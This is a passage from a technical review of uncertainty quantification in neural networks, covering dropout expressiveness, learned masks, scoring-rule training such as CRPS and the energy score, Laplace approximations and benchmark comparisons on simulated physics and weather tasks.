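If one layer contains both η and x, the layers after it form an ordinary deterministic network with η and x as inputs. By the classical universal approximation theorem, such a network can approximate any continuous function, including g, if it is wide enough.

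The theorem also shows the limitation of making only the last layer random. The output is then linear in the random weights, so Gaussian weights can only produce a Gaussian output. Sharma and colleagues exempt classification from this limitation, since a deterministic network can output any set of class probabilities and a single random draw then picks the class.

The continuity condition formally excludes the river that either floods or stays low, since a continuous function cannot jump between the two levels. In practice the restriction is mild, because a generator that rises very steeply from one level to the other assigns only a small probability to the values in between.

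Making more of the network random does not necessarily make it more expressive, because noise in every unit can destroy information about the input. Sharma and colleagues trained two small networks to match the mean and variance of a synthetic dataset. The network with a single random constant in its first layer followed the target mean, but the one whose weights all had a standard deviation of at least 0.25 did not.

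Ordinary dropout meets only some of the theorem's conditions. The masks are independent of the input, and those on the earlier hidden layers act before the final layer. But the masks consist of zeros and ones, not Gaussian values. Sharma and colleagues expect other noise to work if it has a continuous density, which a Bernoulli mask does not. If the mask can remove any unit, the network also has no deterministic units to carry the input forward. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary dropout, although Bülte and colleagues cite it to support dropout's greater expressiveness.

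This leaves open which distributions a large dropout network can represent. It can approximate some that a Gaussian cannot. With a dropout rate of 0.1, for instance, all seven units in a group are kept with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%. A later layer can set the output to one level if all seven are kept and to another if any is dropped, which gives nearly the fifty-fifty forecast for the river. The network can also pass the input to later layers with only a small error by averaging many copies of a unit.

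### Representing a distribution and finding it

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves a more limited theorem that does apply to Bernoulli masks. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function at the same time, whatever the dropout rate. The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input, not skew, separate peaks or the dependence between predictions at different inputs.

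Dropout sampling is also limited if the mask can remove inputs. With one input and a dropout rate of 0.1, the mask removes x in one run in ten on average, and in those runs the output distribution is the same for every x. If the mean predictions at two points differ by 10, the variance must therefore be at least 2.5 at one of them, regardless of the network's depth or training.

With a single hidden layer the variance is much more restricted. If the mask does not touch the inputs, the hidden units aᵢ(x) are fixed before dropout, and the variance of the runs is

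Σ Var(wᵢ) aᵢ(x)²,

where wᵢ is the output weight multiplied by its random mask. Each aᵢ is a ReLU unit, whose square is a convex function of x, so the sum is convex too. Between two points where the network is confident, the variance can therefore never exceed the larger of the two values at the ends. Better training or a different prior cannot change this.

The last-layer Laplace approximation can avoid the restriction even on a tiny network, because its weights are correlated. For example, a network might have one hidden unit that returns x for positive inputs and another that returns −x for negative ones, with an output that is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant, and a prior precision of 1 on all three weights. Two almost noise-free observations at x = −1 and x = 1 fix the sum of the constant and each unit's weight, but the constant can still rise if both units' weights fall by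 the same amount. The variance is then close to 0 at both observations and 1/3 halfway between them, whereas dropout on the same hidden units could not give the midpoint a higher variance than the ends.

Two hidden layers remove this restriction for dropout, but training may still not find a suitable variance. Foong and colleagues fitted networks of different depths to two separate clusters of points and compared them with a Gaussian process that gives the exact Bayesian answer for an infinitely wide network. Between the clusters, the dropout networks' standard deviations were often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers did not help. In another test, they started variational training from weights that already gave a high variance in the gap, and training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible. Djupskås and colleagues' flat intervals also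 came from networks with two hidden layers, which by this theorem could have represented wider intervals.

Foong and colleagues then tested how this affects active learning, using a dataset about ship engines with 14 inputs. Each method started with 5 labelled points and added 50 more, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The Gaussian process ended with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when it added random points. Dropout with one hidden layer ended with an error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random points. Dropout networks with two to four hidden layers did about as well as with random points, or slightly better. They picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the size of the effect is not typical.

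Sharma and colleagues found a related case in which training failed to reach a distribution that the network could represent. They used variational training with an independent Gaussian for each random weight. A network with a random output layer gave much more uncertain predictions between clusters of data than one whose weights were all random, although the second network had 200 times as many random weights and could have represented the same uncertainty.

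### Learning the dropout masks

Ordinary dropout removes each unit independently of the others. Lorenzon and Regazzoni (2026), in *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty*, let training decide which units should weaken or survive together. Their method produces a prediction in four steps:

1. Draw an independent number between 0 and 1 for every hidden unit, using the same smooth version of a mask as concrete dropout.
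2. Move the whole mask gradually to a new position, following a direction that a small second network computes from the current mask. Each entry's movement can depend on all the others, so the entries become dependent.
3. Multiply the hidden units by the new mask.
4. Use the same mask for every input in that draw, so that each draw is one function.

Both networks learn together from the energy score, with a small penalty on how far the masks move.

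To test whether this can produce two peaks, Lorenzon and Regazzoni used the curves

y = tanh(x³ ± 0.15 exp(−12x²)), for x between −1 and 1,

with 32 training points on each branch. At x = 0 the outcomes are about −0.15 and 0.15 with equal probability, and towards the ends the branches merge. The network had two hidden layers of eight units. It gave two peaks near the middle and a single narrow one where the branches coincide. The distribution of masks is the same for every x, so the change from one peak to two comes from the way the main network uses the mask. A Gaussian head would have had its highest density at 0, between the branches. The test did not include ordinary dropout, so it does not reveal whether learning the masks was necessary.

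Lorenzon and Regazzoni compared learned masks with MC dropout on a simulated material that settles into a pattern on a 64 × 64 grid. With 204 training patterns, the 90% intervals from the learned masks covered 90.5% of the true values and were 60% narrower than those from MC dropout, which covered 87.5%. A smaller experiment, with 102 training patterns and three runs per method, separates the effect of the loss from that of the masks. "Coverage error" is the average gap between stated and actual coverage.

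| Method | Root mean square error | Energy score | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.199 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| Score-trained dropout | 0.190 | 0.081 | 0.166 |
| Smooth independent masks, score-trained | 0.207 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| Learned masks, score-trained | 0.150 | 0.046 | 0.033 |

Most of the gain therefore came from learning the masks. Dependence in the masks may not be the cause, because changing the masks also changes how much each unit varies on its own. The network also predicts one grid point at a time, so these scores do not measure whether the points of a pattern vary together correctly.

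Results on measured data varied much more. The coverage errors were 0.69 on a dataset about the consistency of wet concrete and 0.72 on one about the area burned by forest fires. Since the stated levels were 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the intervals contained on average only about 10% and 7% of the outcomes, respectively. Being able to represent a complicated distribution did not prevent severe overconfidence on these two datasets.

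### Sharing a few random numbers across a whole field

Dependence between grid points can also come from giving them the same noise. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a global weather model that forecasts 87 million values for each six-hour step. All the randomness in a step comes from 32 standard normal numbers, which control how the network rescales its hidden units. The rescaling is the same at every location and amounts to a random change in the weights. Four separately trained copies of the network add further variation.

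Training uses only the CRPS at single locations, so it cannot guarantee that the points vary together correctly, as the example of the 100 grid points shows. Even if all the points share a single z, the loss doesn't determine its sign at each point. If half the points use z and the other half use −z, every CRPS stays the same, but the standard deviation of the average drops from 1 °C to 0.

FGN nevertheless learned much of the joint structure. Alet and colleagues checked this by averaging the forecasts over regions of 120 to 3,828 km and computing the CRPS of those averages. FGN's CRPS was on average 8.7% better than GenCast's, an earlier Google DeepMind model trained explicitly on the joint distribution. Its CRPS was also 7.5% better for regional maxima and 4.8% better for wind speed, which depends on the relation between two predicted wind components. A reduced version of FGN, with GenCast's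 size and time step, one trained copy and no training on longer forecasts, still outperformed GenCast in most of these comparisons, so the joint structure does not depend on those additions.

Alet and colleagues speculate that the model learns how the weather at different places varies together because it has only 32 random inputs, shared across all locations. With so few numbers to vary and the same weights everywhere, learning this may be the easiest way to get the spread right at every location. Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *STIPP*, a model for weather stations in the French Alps, and also present the importance of low-dimensional noise as a hypothesis.

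The design lacks the generality of the universality theorem, which requires about as many noise variables as output values. Each forecast has 87 million values, but for a given input, each copy of FGN can produce only a 32-dimensional set of forecasts. That restriction probably helps FGN produce plausible weather, but it may also be too tight. Some humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suspect that a few more random inputs might remove them.

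## How the training loss changes the result

Each of the three methods combines a sampler with a training loss, and either can be changed without the other. The sampler draws random outputs from the trained network, for example by applying dropout masks or by adding σz to a mean. The loss determines the weights that the sampler uses. MC dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation usually start from a network trained for point accuracy, so training does not reward a realistic spread.

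For dropout, squared error even penalises the spread. If f is the output of one run and f̄ the average over all masks, the expected loss on one observation is

E(f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + Var(f).

Training therefore reduces the variance of the runs wherever this costs little accuracy. The spread at prediction time is whatever training has not removed.

### Comparing samples with the observation and with each other

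Score training draws several samples for each training example, u₁ to u_M, and minimises an estimate of a proper score. For the energy score the estimate is

(1/M) Σ ‖uⱼ − y‖ − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σ ‖uⱼ − uₕ‖,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different samples. If the samples are 1, 2 and 4 and the observation is 3, the average distance to the observation is 1.33 and half the average distance between samples is 1, so the score is 0.33.

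With the first term alone, the best forecast would put every sample at the same point, as in training on absolute error. The second term rewards samples for lying apart. To see why its weight is one half, suppose that the outcomes are normal with standard deviation σ and the samples are normal around the same mean with standard deviation s. If the second term is multiplied by λ, the best spread is

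s = λσ / √(2 − λ²).

The best spread equals σ when λ is 1 and zero when λ is 0. When λ is √2 or more, there is no best spread, because widening the samples always improves the score. *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (2025) studies a loss with this adjustable weight, for λ between 0 and 1.

The same formula shows why the estimate divides by M(M − 1). Dividing by M² instead, which counts each sample's zero distance to itself, is the same as setting λ to (M − 1)/M. The best spread is then 0.79σ with eight samples and 0.53σ with three. The unbiased version has a smaller defect: if all samples but one equal the observation, the last one can lie anywhere without changing the loss, because its distance adds the same amount to both terms. Greenbury and colleagues train with a weight between the two versions. When they tried the unbiased version, accuracy stayed similar, while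 coverage improved on one physical system and got worse over long forecasts on another.

Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021) set out the general approach in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*. Any score defined as an expectation over the model's own distribution gives unbiased gradient estimates from samples, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent works. Generative adversarial networks, the main alternative they considered, need a second network that learns to evaluate the samples, and this training can collapse to almost identical outputs. With dropout, each mask stays fixed while the gradient passes through the units that the mask keeps.

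A score-trained spread covers all the differences between predictions and training observations, including data noise, so it needs no separate noise term. But like a learned variance, it shrinks to zero if the network fits its training data exactly, and it is not guaranteed to widen far from the data. Greenbury and colleagues also saw coverage get worse in some runs while the validation loss was still improving, which they describe as a drift towards training on absolute error. They therefore chose the final weights by the interval score on validation data. This clearly helped on the quantum fluid but made little difference on most of the other systems.

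### A Gaussian head on a large field

The energy score reduces a whole field to a few distances, which limits what it can teach a head that predicts each grid point separately. The following approximation is a direct calculation from the formula, not a published result. Let

e = √Σ(yᵢ − μᵢ)² and s = √Σσᵢ²,

so that e is the length of the error in the mean and s is the total standard deviation. The squared distance from a sample to the observation has expected value e² + s². If many grid points contribute to it, their random variations largely cancel, and the distance is close to √(e² + s²). Two samples differ by a variance of 2σᵢ² at each point, so the distance between them is close to √2 s. The energy score is therefore about

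√(e² + s²) − s/√2.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = e, where the score is e/√2, or about 0.71e. A deterministic prediction with the same mean scores e. Adding noise of the right total size therefore lowers the energy score by about 29% without making the mean more accurate.

To this order of approximation, it hardly matters which grid points have the variance. Suppose the errors at 10,000 grid points are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The table compares a correct forecast with one that puts nearly all the variance into 1% of the points.

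| | Correct forecast | Concentrated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 °C everywhere | 10 °C at 100 points, almost 0 elsewhere |
| Total standard deviation s | 100 | 100 |
| Expected energy score | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Average CRPS | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | about 1% |

The correct forecast still has the lower energy score, as strict propriety requires, but only by about 0.1%. The distance between a single sample and the observation varies by about 1 from draw to draw, more than ten times this difference. The gradient is also of little help, because in the approximation the derivative with respect to σᵢ² is the same at every point, and it is zero everywhere once s equals e. The total spread can still adapt to each input, so the head can learn which fields are hard to predict, but it learns much less about where in a field the errors will be.

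On the shallow-water equations, the Gaussian head of Bülte and colleagues covered very few true values, although its energy score was about 0.71 times its error. Both results may have occurred because a small part of the field had most of the variance.

Averaging the CRPS over grid points avoids this problem because each standard deviation must fit the errors at its own point. This loss ignores dependence between points, which a pointwise head cannot represent anyway. For such a head, the average CRPS is strictly proper, as the energy score is, and the table suggests that it gives a much stronger training signal.

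For samplers that can represent dependence, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two additional scores for spatial data. The variogram score compares the predicted and observed differences between pairs of locations, with more weight on nearby pairs. It does not change if the whole forecast is too warm by a constant, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A patched score sums a score, such as the energy score, over small windows. By the calculation above, the total spread would have to match the error in each window separately. The patched score ignores dependence between distant locations, but adding the energy score of the whole field makes the sum strictly proper.

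The energy score also responds weakly to errors in the correlation between outputs. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) describes this weakness as well documented and proposes a conditional CRPS instead, which scores the forecast for one output given the value of another. In a small experiment with two outputs, the conditional CRPS was more sensitive to a wrong correlation than either the energy score or the NLL.

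### The same dropout network with two losses

Greenbury and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute ran the cleanest test of the loss on its own by training the same dropout network on either the CRPS or squared error. The network was a transformer with about 80 million weights and a dropout rate of 0.1. It predicted the next four states of a simulation on a 64 × 64 grid from the present state, using ten runs, each with new dropout masks. The simulations covered four systems: a swirling flow that spreads and smooths out (advection–diffusion), rising smoke, a chemical reaction that forms spots and stripes, and the quantum fluid.

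In the table, "error" is the root mean square error of the average prediction, scaled by the variation in the data. "Coverage error" is the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over levels from 5% to 95%.

| System | Error, squared-error training | Error, CRPS training | Coverage error, squared-error training | Coverage error, CRPS training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion | 0.0048 | 0.00028 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
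| Chemical reaction | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Smoke | 0.019 | 0.0062 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

CRPS training gave a lower error on all four systems, by factors ranging from 1.1 on the quantum fluid to 17 on advection–diffusion. Coverage improved on three systems, but only the improvement on smoke was large. The gap of 0.01 on the quantum fluid is no bigger than the changes Greenbury and colleagues saw when they retrained another of their models on new data. On advection–diffusion, the CRPS-trained network overestimated its uncertainty, with a spread about twice the size of its error.

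The two versions differed in more than the loss. CRPS training used eight masks for each example, and squared-error training used one. To keep the number of network runs per update equal, each squared-error update used eight times as many different examples. Only the squared-error version had a penalty on large weights.

The penalty, 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the squared weights, could matter a great deal. With 80 million weights of typical size 0.001, it comes to 0.0008, while the squared error on advection–diffusion was about 0.00002. It could keep the network from fitting the data closely, and would do the most harm where very small errors are possible. The results fit this pattern, since the advantage of CRPS training shrinks steadily from the easiest system to the hardest. The experiment therefore shows that the CRPS version was better as a whole, but not how much of the gain came from the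 loss.

Some gain in accuracy is plausible even without these differences. In the one-weight example with a dropout rate of 0.1, squared error gave an average prediction of 1.8 at x = 1, where the observations average 2. With many observations, minimising the CRPS raises that average to 1.91. But the standard deviation of the predictions rises only from 0.60 to 0.64, while that of the observations is 1. A single mask entry cannot produce a normal distribution, whatever the loss. In a small experiment, Lorenzon and Regazzoni likewise found that score-trained dropout gave slightly lower errors but much worse coverage until they also changed the masks.

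Greenbury and colleagues also kept the CRPS as the training loss and changed the sampler. Replacing dropout with Gaussian noise that rescales the hidden units lowered the error by 10% to 36%. The coverage error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 on advection–diffusion but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 on the chemical reaction, so the sampler still affects calibration when the loss stays the same.

### Losses for a Gaussian head

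A Gaussian head can train on the NLL, the CRPS, the energy score or, if only the mean matters, squared error. For one output, the derivative of the CRPS with respect to the mean has size

2Φ(|y − μ|/σ) − 1,

which never exceeds 1. For the earlier pair of examples with an error of 1 and variances of 0.1 and 10, the NLL gradients differed by a factor of 100. With the CRPS the gradients are 1.00 and 0.25, a ratio of 4, so the CRPS weakens this effect without the reweighting that β-NLL uses. On a large field, the energy score removes the effect within each field. The gradient at point i is about (μᵢ − yᵢ)/√(e² + s²), which does not depend on that point's own variance.

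The losses also differ in which errors they penalize most. If the true standard deviation is 1, a forecast of 0.5 raises the expected NLL by 0.81 and a forecast of 2 raises it by 0.32. The expected CRPS rises more for the forecast of 2, by 0.09 compared with 0.05 for the forecast of 0.5. A network that cannot get every variance right will therefore tend to make wider forecasts when trained with the NLL and narrower ones when trained with the CRPS or the energy score.

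*Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) reports a difference in this direction for networks that predict a Gaussian over the coordinates of boxes around objects in photographs. Training on the energy score gave narrower and better-calibrated distributions than training on the NLL.

Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026) also include squared error in their comparison in *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*. Their network estimates five cloud properties from satellite measurements. It returns a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, built from a triangular matrix L as LLᵀ so that it is always valid. They trained it on about 25 million simulated measurements. The table shows results with realistic measurement noise added to the inputs. The first five rows are root mean square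 errors of the predicted mean.

| | Squared error | Energy score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical thickness (logarithm) | 0.566 | 0.540 | 0.664 |
| Cloud fraction | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.194 |
| Ice fraction | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.237 |
| Size of water droplets (μm) | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Size of ice particles (μm) | 9.3 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Energy score | – | 3.96 | 6.08 |

Training on the energy score gave the most accurate means, and the NLL gave the least accurate. Without the added noise the order was the same, but the energy score's advantage over squared error was only 1% to 3%. Training on the NLL was unstable because some predicted variances became very small. The network trained on the score reported in the last row has an advantage in that row, but the errors in the means are a fair comparison.

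This is good evidence against training a plain NLL head. It is weaker evidence against the NLL in general, because Franzoni and colleagues did not test β-NLL or the other remedies for collapsing variances. They also checked calibration in detail only for the energy-score network. Its intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean contained between 69% and 76% of the true values, compared with an ideal of 68%. The network also had only five outputs, so training with the energy score could misplace the variance in far fewer ways than it could with thousands of grid points.

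### Sampled and closed-form scores

The energy score of a multivariate Gaussian has no closed form, so training on it requires samples. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without sampling, using the CRPS and wind speed forecasts for the Netherlands. They trained 1,000 models, some on the closed-form CRPS and some on an estimate from 250 samples, and the two groups performed almost identically, including for winds above 12 m/s. The models were linear, with one output and a normal distribution cut off at zero, so the result may not hold for deep networks. The comparison also does not cover very small samples.

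For a single output, a closed form also exists when the forecast is a mixture of several normal distributions. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the fact that, for a normal variable Z with mean a and standard deviation b,

E|Z| = b√(2/π) exp(−a²/(2b²)) + a(2Φ(a/b) − 1).

Both terms of the score are weighted sums of such expressions, one for each component or pair of components. For the river that is equally likely to stay at its normal level or rise by 2 metres, a mixture with a peak of standard deviation 0.1 at each level has a CRPS of 0.51, compared with 0.60 for a single Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The CRPS therefore rewards the correct shape, but not by much.

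Sampling allows losses that have no convenient formula. To improve storm forecasts, Hakvoort and colleagues multiplied the integrand of the CRPS by a weight that depends on wind speed. When the weight included only speeds above 12 m/s, linear models got better at predicting winds above 15 m/s but much worse at predicting ordinary ones. Neural networks with a more gradual weight improved above 12 m/s without a noticeable loss below. That improvement was smaller than the one from using a neural network in the first place. A weight tuned for one kind of model did not work well for the other.

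### Why the Laplace approximation needs a likelihood

A last-layer Laplace approximation accounts for model uncertainty, but its derivation requires the training loss to be a negative log-likelihood. The CRPS and the energy score are not negative log-likelihoods, and even their scale is arbitrary, so the derivation does not apply to a network trained on either score.

In the one-weight example, suppose someone fits w by minimising the CRPS of a normal forecast with mean wx and standard deviation 1. Each observation at x = 1 then adds 1/√π, or 0.564, to the curvature on average, where the NLL would add 1. With 9 observations and the usual prior, the variance (the inverse curvature) is 0.16 instead of the correct 0.10. If the outputs are changed from centimetres to millimetres, the CRPS becomes ten times larger, and the variance, converted back to centimetres, becomes 0.02. Changing units adds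 only a constant to an NLL, so its curvature gives the same answer in both.

Statisticians have a correction for general losses, known as the sandwich covariance:

H⁻¹JH⁻¹,

where H is the curvature of the loss and J is the sum of the squared gradients from the individual examples. In the example without the prior, H is 5.08 and J is 3, which gives a variance of 0.116. The result no longer depends on the units and is close to 1/9, the variance of an ordinary average of the 9 observations. But it describes how much the fitted weight would vary between repeated datasets, which is not the same as a posterior, and it takes more than the inverse curvature that standard Laplace software computes.

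Applying the Laplace approximation to score-trained dropout raises two further problems. First, the weights minimise a loss averaged over random masks, so they generally do not minimise the loss with the masks switched off, and the Laplace expansion has no valid centre. Second, training has already fitted the spread of the masked runs to the network's total error, so adding weight uncertainty would count part of that error twice. A Gaussian head trained on the NLL does have a likelihood, so the Laplace approximation can in principle be applied to it if the curvature includes the weights that produce the variance as well as those that produce the mean.

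## Direct comparisons on the same tasks

Bülte and colleagues compared score-trained dropout, a score-trained Gaussian head, MC dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation on the same tasks, with a deterministic network as a reference. On each task, all four methods used the same neural operator architecture, usually a Fourier neural operator, which processes fields partly as sums of waves.

They trained every method ten times from different random starts and averaged the results. Score training used three samples per example, and testing used 100. Since the dropout rate strongly affects the predictive distribution, they tuned it separately for each method. There were four tasks:

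- **Darcy flow** is steady flow through a porous material. The network receives a map of the material's properties and predicts the flow. Training used a 64 × 64 grid and testing a 128 × 128 grid.
- **The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation** is a chaotic equation that describes unstable flame fronts, among other things. The network receives 20 time steps and predicts the next 20.
- **The shallow-water equations** describe a thin layer of fluid, here on a rotating sphere with the Earth's parameters. The forecasts are for one or ten hours ahead.
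- **European temperature** uses a reconstruction of past weather. The network receives 60 hours of temperatures near the ground and predicts the next 60.

The first table shows the CRPS, where lower is better. The shallow-water columns in both tables are for one-hour forecasts.

| CRPS | Darcy flow | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Shallow water | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 0.078 | 0.710 | 0.124 | 0.0267 |
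| Score-trained dropout | 0.046 | 0.550 | 0.090 | 0.0187 |
| Score-trained Gaussian head | 0.071 | 0.474 | 0.156 | 0.0204 |
| MC dropout | 0.067 | 0.597 | 0.094 | 0.0214 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.062 | 0.608 | 0.140 | 0.0210 |

The second shows the coverage of 95% intervals, followed by their average width.

| Coverage, width | Darcy flow | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Shallow water | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
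| Score-trained dropout | 98%, 0.37 | 76%, 3.09 | 98%, 0.90 | 86%, 0.098 |
| Score-trained Gaussian head | 47%, 0.12 | 94%, 3.26 | 2.7%, 0.084 | 65%, 0.058 |
| MC dropout | 52%, 0.12 | 36%, 0.60 | 60%, 0.26 | 45%, 0.035 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 98%, 0.57 | 40%, 0.82 | 91%, 1.09 | 70%, 0.080 |

### Why the ranking changes

On Darcy flow, the intervals from score-trained dropout and the Laplace approximation both covered 98% of the true values, but those from score-trained dropout were about a third narrower, partly because its mean prediction was more accurate. The error of the mean prediction was 0.077 for score-trained dropout, 0.099 for Laplace and 0.097 for the deterministic network. Dropout alone does not explain the lower error, since MC dropout had an error of 0.100.

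On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the Gaussian head moves from the worst CRPS of the four to the best. The equation is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state grow quickly and large errors remain even if the network has learned the equation well. MC dropout and the Laplace approximation measure only how much the output changes when part of the network varies, which here was far less than the actual error. The Gaussian head learned the size of the error from the training data. However, its intervals are not very informative, because they are 3.26 wide and the solution in the paper's example plot mostly stays between about −2 and 2.

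No method reached 95% coverage on the temperature data. Score-trained dropout came closest and also had the best CRPS. Laplace's coverage varied much more between runs than MC dropout's, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 0.15. Temperatures were harder to predict over land than over the sea. Coverage differed clearly between land and sea for MC dropout and the Gaussian head, but hardly at all for score-trained dropout and Laplace.

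Bülte and colleagues repeated the first two tasks with a U-shaped neural operator. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the methods ranked the same by coverage, with 91% for the Gaussian head, 78% for score-trained dropout, 26% for Laplace and 20% for MC dropout. On Darcy flow, where the new network's errors were about twice as large, coverage fell from 98% to 75% for the Laplace approximation and from 98% to 91% for score-trained dropout. The good Laplace result on Darcy flow therefore depended on the network as well as the task.

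The dropout rate mattered too. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Bülte and colleagues tried score-trained dropout with 25 combinations of two rates, one for ordinary units and one for spatial frequencies. Coverage ranged from 73% to 91%. Lower rates mostly gave better coverage and a better NLL, while higher rates gave a slightly lower error and energy score, so tuning for the energy score sacrifices some coverage. No combination had a CRPS below 0.518, so the Gaussian head would still have done better than dropout on this task.

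Raising both dropout rates from 0.02 to 0.2 narrowed the average interval width from 3.64 to 3.05, whereas a higher rate usually widens the intervals in MC dropout. Score training adjusts the weights along with the spread, so the rate no longer sets the width directly.

Raising the number of samples used in training from 3 to 50 helped less, increasing coverage from 76% to 80% for score-trained dropout and from 94.0% to 94.5% for the Gaussian head.

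### What a noise term could have changed

The MC dropout samples in this comparison are the masked network's outputs, without added noise. Their intervals are narrow partly because they leave out the noise term in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation. Adding a constant variance fitted to validation errors would have widened the intervals, even on a noise-free simulation.

Under the approximation for large fields, the energy score falls to about 0.71 times the error of the mean if independent noise brings the total spread up to the size of the error. The table applies this rough estimate to the errors that Bülte and colleagues report for MC dropout.

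| Energy score | MC dropout, as reported | MC dropout with noise, estimated | Best reported by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.754 | 0.611 | 0.608 |
| Shallow water, one hour | 0.237 | 0.214 | 0.222 |
| Temperature | 0.0202 | 0.0170 | 0.0174 |

By this estimate, MC dropout with suitable noise would match or slightly beat the best method on three of the four tasks. The noise level need not be exact, since a total spread 30% above or below the error raises the energy score by less than 3%. Score-trained dropout keeps a clear lead only on Darcy flow, because its mean is more accurate there.

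The estimate covers only the energy score, which is insensitive to where in the field the noise goes. A constant noise level would do less well on the CRPS if some regions are much harder to predict than others. Still, the estimate shows that MC dropout's poor results in this comparison are weak evidence against dropout masks themselves and better evidence against using the spread of the masked outputs as the whole forecast.

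For the Laplace results, Bülte and colleagues do not report how they set the prior precision or whether they added noise, and both choices directly affect the width of the predictive distribution. A last-layer Laplace approximation leaves the mean of the trained network unchanged, so its error should match that of the deterministic network, apart from a small increase due to sampling. But the Laplace error was lower on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (0.877 against 0.903) and much higher on shallow water (0.426 against 0.315). The underlying networks were therefore probably different, and some of the gap on shallow water may not be due to the Laplace approximation.

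The comparison also includes no Gaussian head trained on the NLL or on the average CRPS.

### Variance in the wrong place

The Gaussian head produced the strangest result, on one-hour shallow-water forecasts. Its 95% intervals contained 2.7% of the true values, and its NLL was 2.3 × 10¹⁰, which implies a root mean square error of more than 200,000 predicted standard deviations. Yet its energy score was 0.274, only moderately worse than the 0.222 of score-trained dropout.

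Bülte and colleagues attribute the NLL to predicted variances that collapsed to zero, and suggest that the optimisation may have failed. But if all the variances had collapsed, the energy score would have equalled the error, 0.387. The score was 0.708 times the error, as expected when the total spread is right, so the head probably put nearly all the variance in a small part of each field.

A second set of runs supports this explanation. The results so far come from two-step training, which adds a phase where the network makes a second forecast from its first. Bülte and colleagues also evaluated networks trained without this phase.

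| Gaussian head, one-hour forecast | One-step training | Two-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | 0.313 | 0.387 |
| Energy score divided by error | 0.705 | 0.708 |
| Average width of 95% intervals | 0.497 | 0.084 |
| Coverage | 69% | 2.7% |
| CRPS divided by error | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The ratio of energy score to error is nearly the same in both columns, so the total spread was close to the error in both cases. Two-step training raised both the error and the total spread by about a quarter, but the average interval shrank to a sixth of its width, so the variance must have become much more concentrated.

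The CRPS also fits this explanation. For the deterministic network, which has no spread, the CRPS is 0.39 times the error. The Gaussian head had almost the same ratio after two-step training, as it would if its predictions had almost no spread at most grid points. This is still an inference from test-set averages, and it does not explain why two-step training made the concentration so much worse.

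Training also affected the other methods, though less. MC dropout had a better CRPS after two-step training (0.094 against 0.119) but lower coverage (60% against 71%). Score-trained dropout hardly changed, with a CRPS of 0.090 and coverage of 98% both times.

Bülte and colleagues calculate that score-trained dropout had a 17% lower CRPS than the Gaussian head on average over the four tasks. Using one-step training for the shallow-water task would reduce this advantage to about 10%.

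### Ten-hour forecasts

No method gave good ten-hour forecasts of the shallow-water equations. After two-step training, the deterministic network had the lowest error, at 0.92, followed by the Gaussian head at 1.18, score-trained dropout at 1.24 and the Laplace approximation at 1.54. Laplace had the highest coverage, at 58%. Coverage for score-trained dropout fell from 98% at one hour to 49% at ten hours. The spread it had learned for short forecasts did not grow enough as errors accumulated.

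MC dropout had an average error of about 910,000 across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 million. One enormous error and nine ordinary ones would produce a standard deviation about three times the mean, so MC dropout seems to have failed in only one run. Bülte and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it cannot be combined with two-step training.

With one-step training, the score-trained methods became unstable. Score-trained dropout had an average error of 2,800 with a standard deviation of 8,300, which again suggests one failed run. The Gaussian head's figures were 9,400 and 20,000, which would fit two failures of similar size. MC dropout remained stable, with an error of 1.33. Averages over ten runs are therefore a poor measure of the error in a typical ten-hour forecast, and a median would have been more informative.

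### Five tasks with irregular shapes

A newer comparison reaches a different ranking. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad, 2026) tested MC dropout, score-trained dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation on five problems in which the object's shape varies. The networks predicted stress in a material with a hole, flow around aircraft wings and through pipes, and flow around two collections of vehicle shapes. All methods used the Transolver, a transformer-based neural operator. Each task had 400 or 500 training examples, and each method had five training runs.

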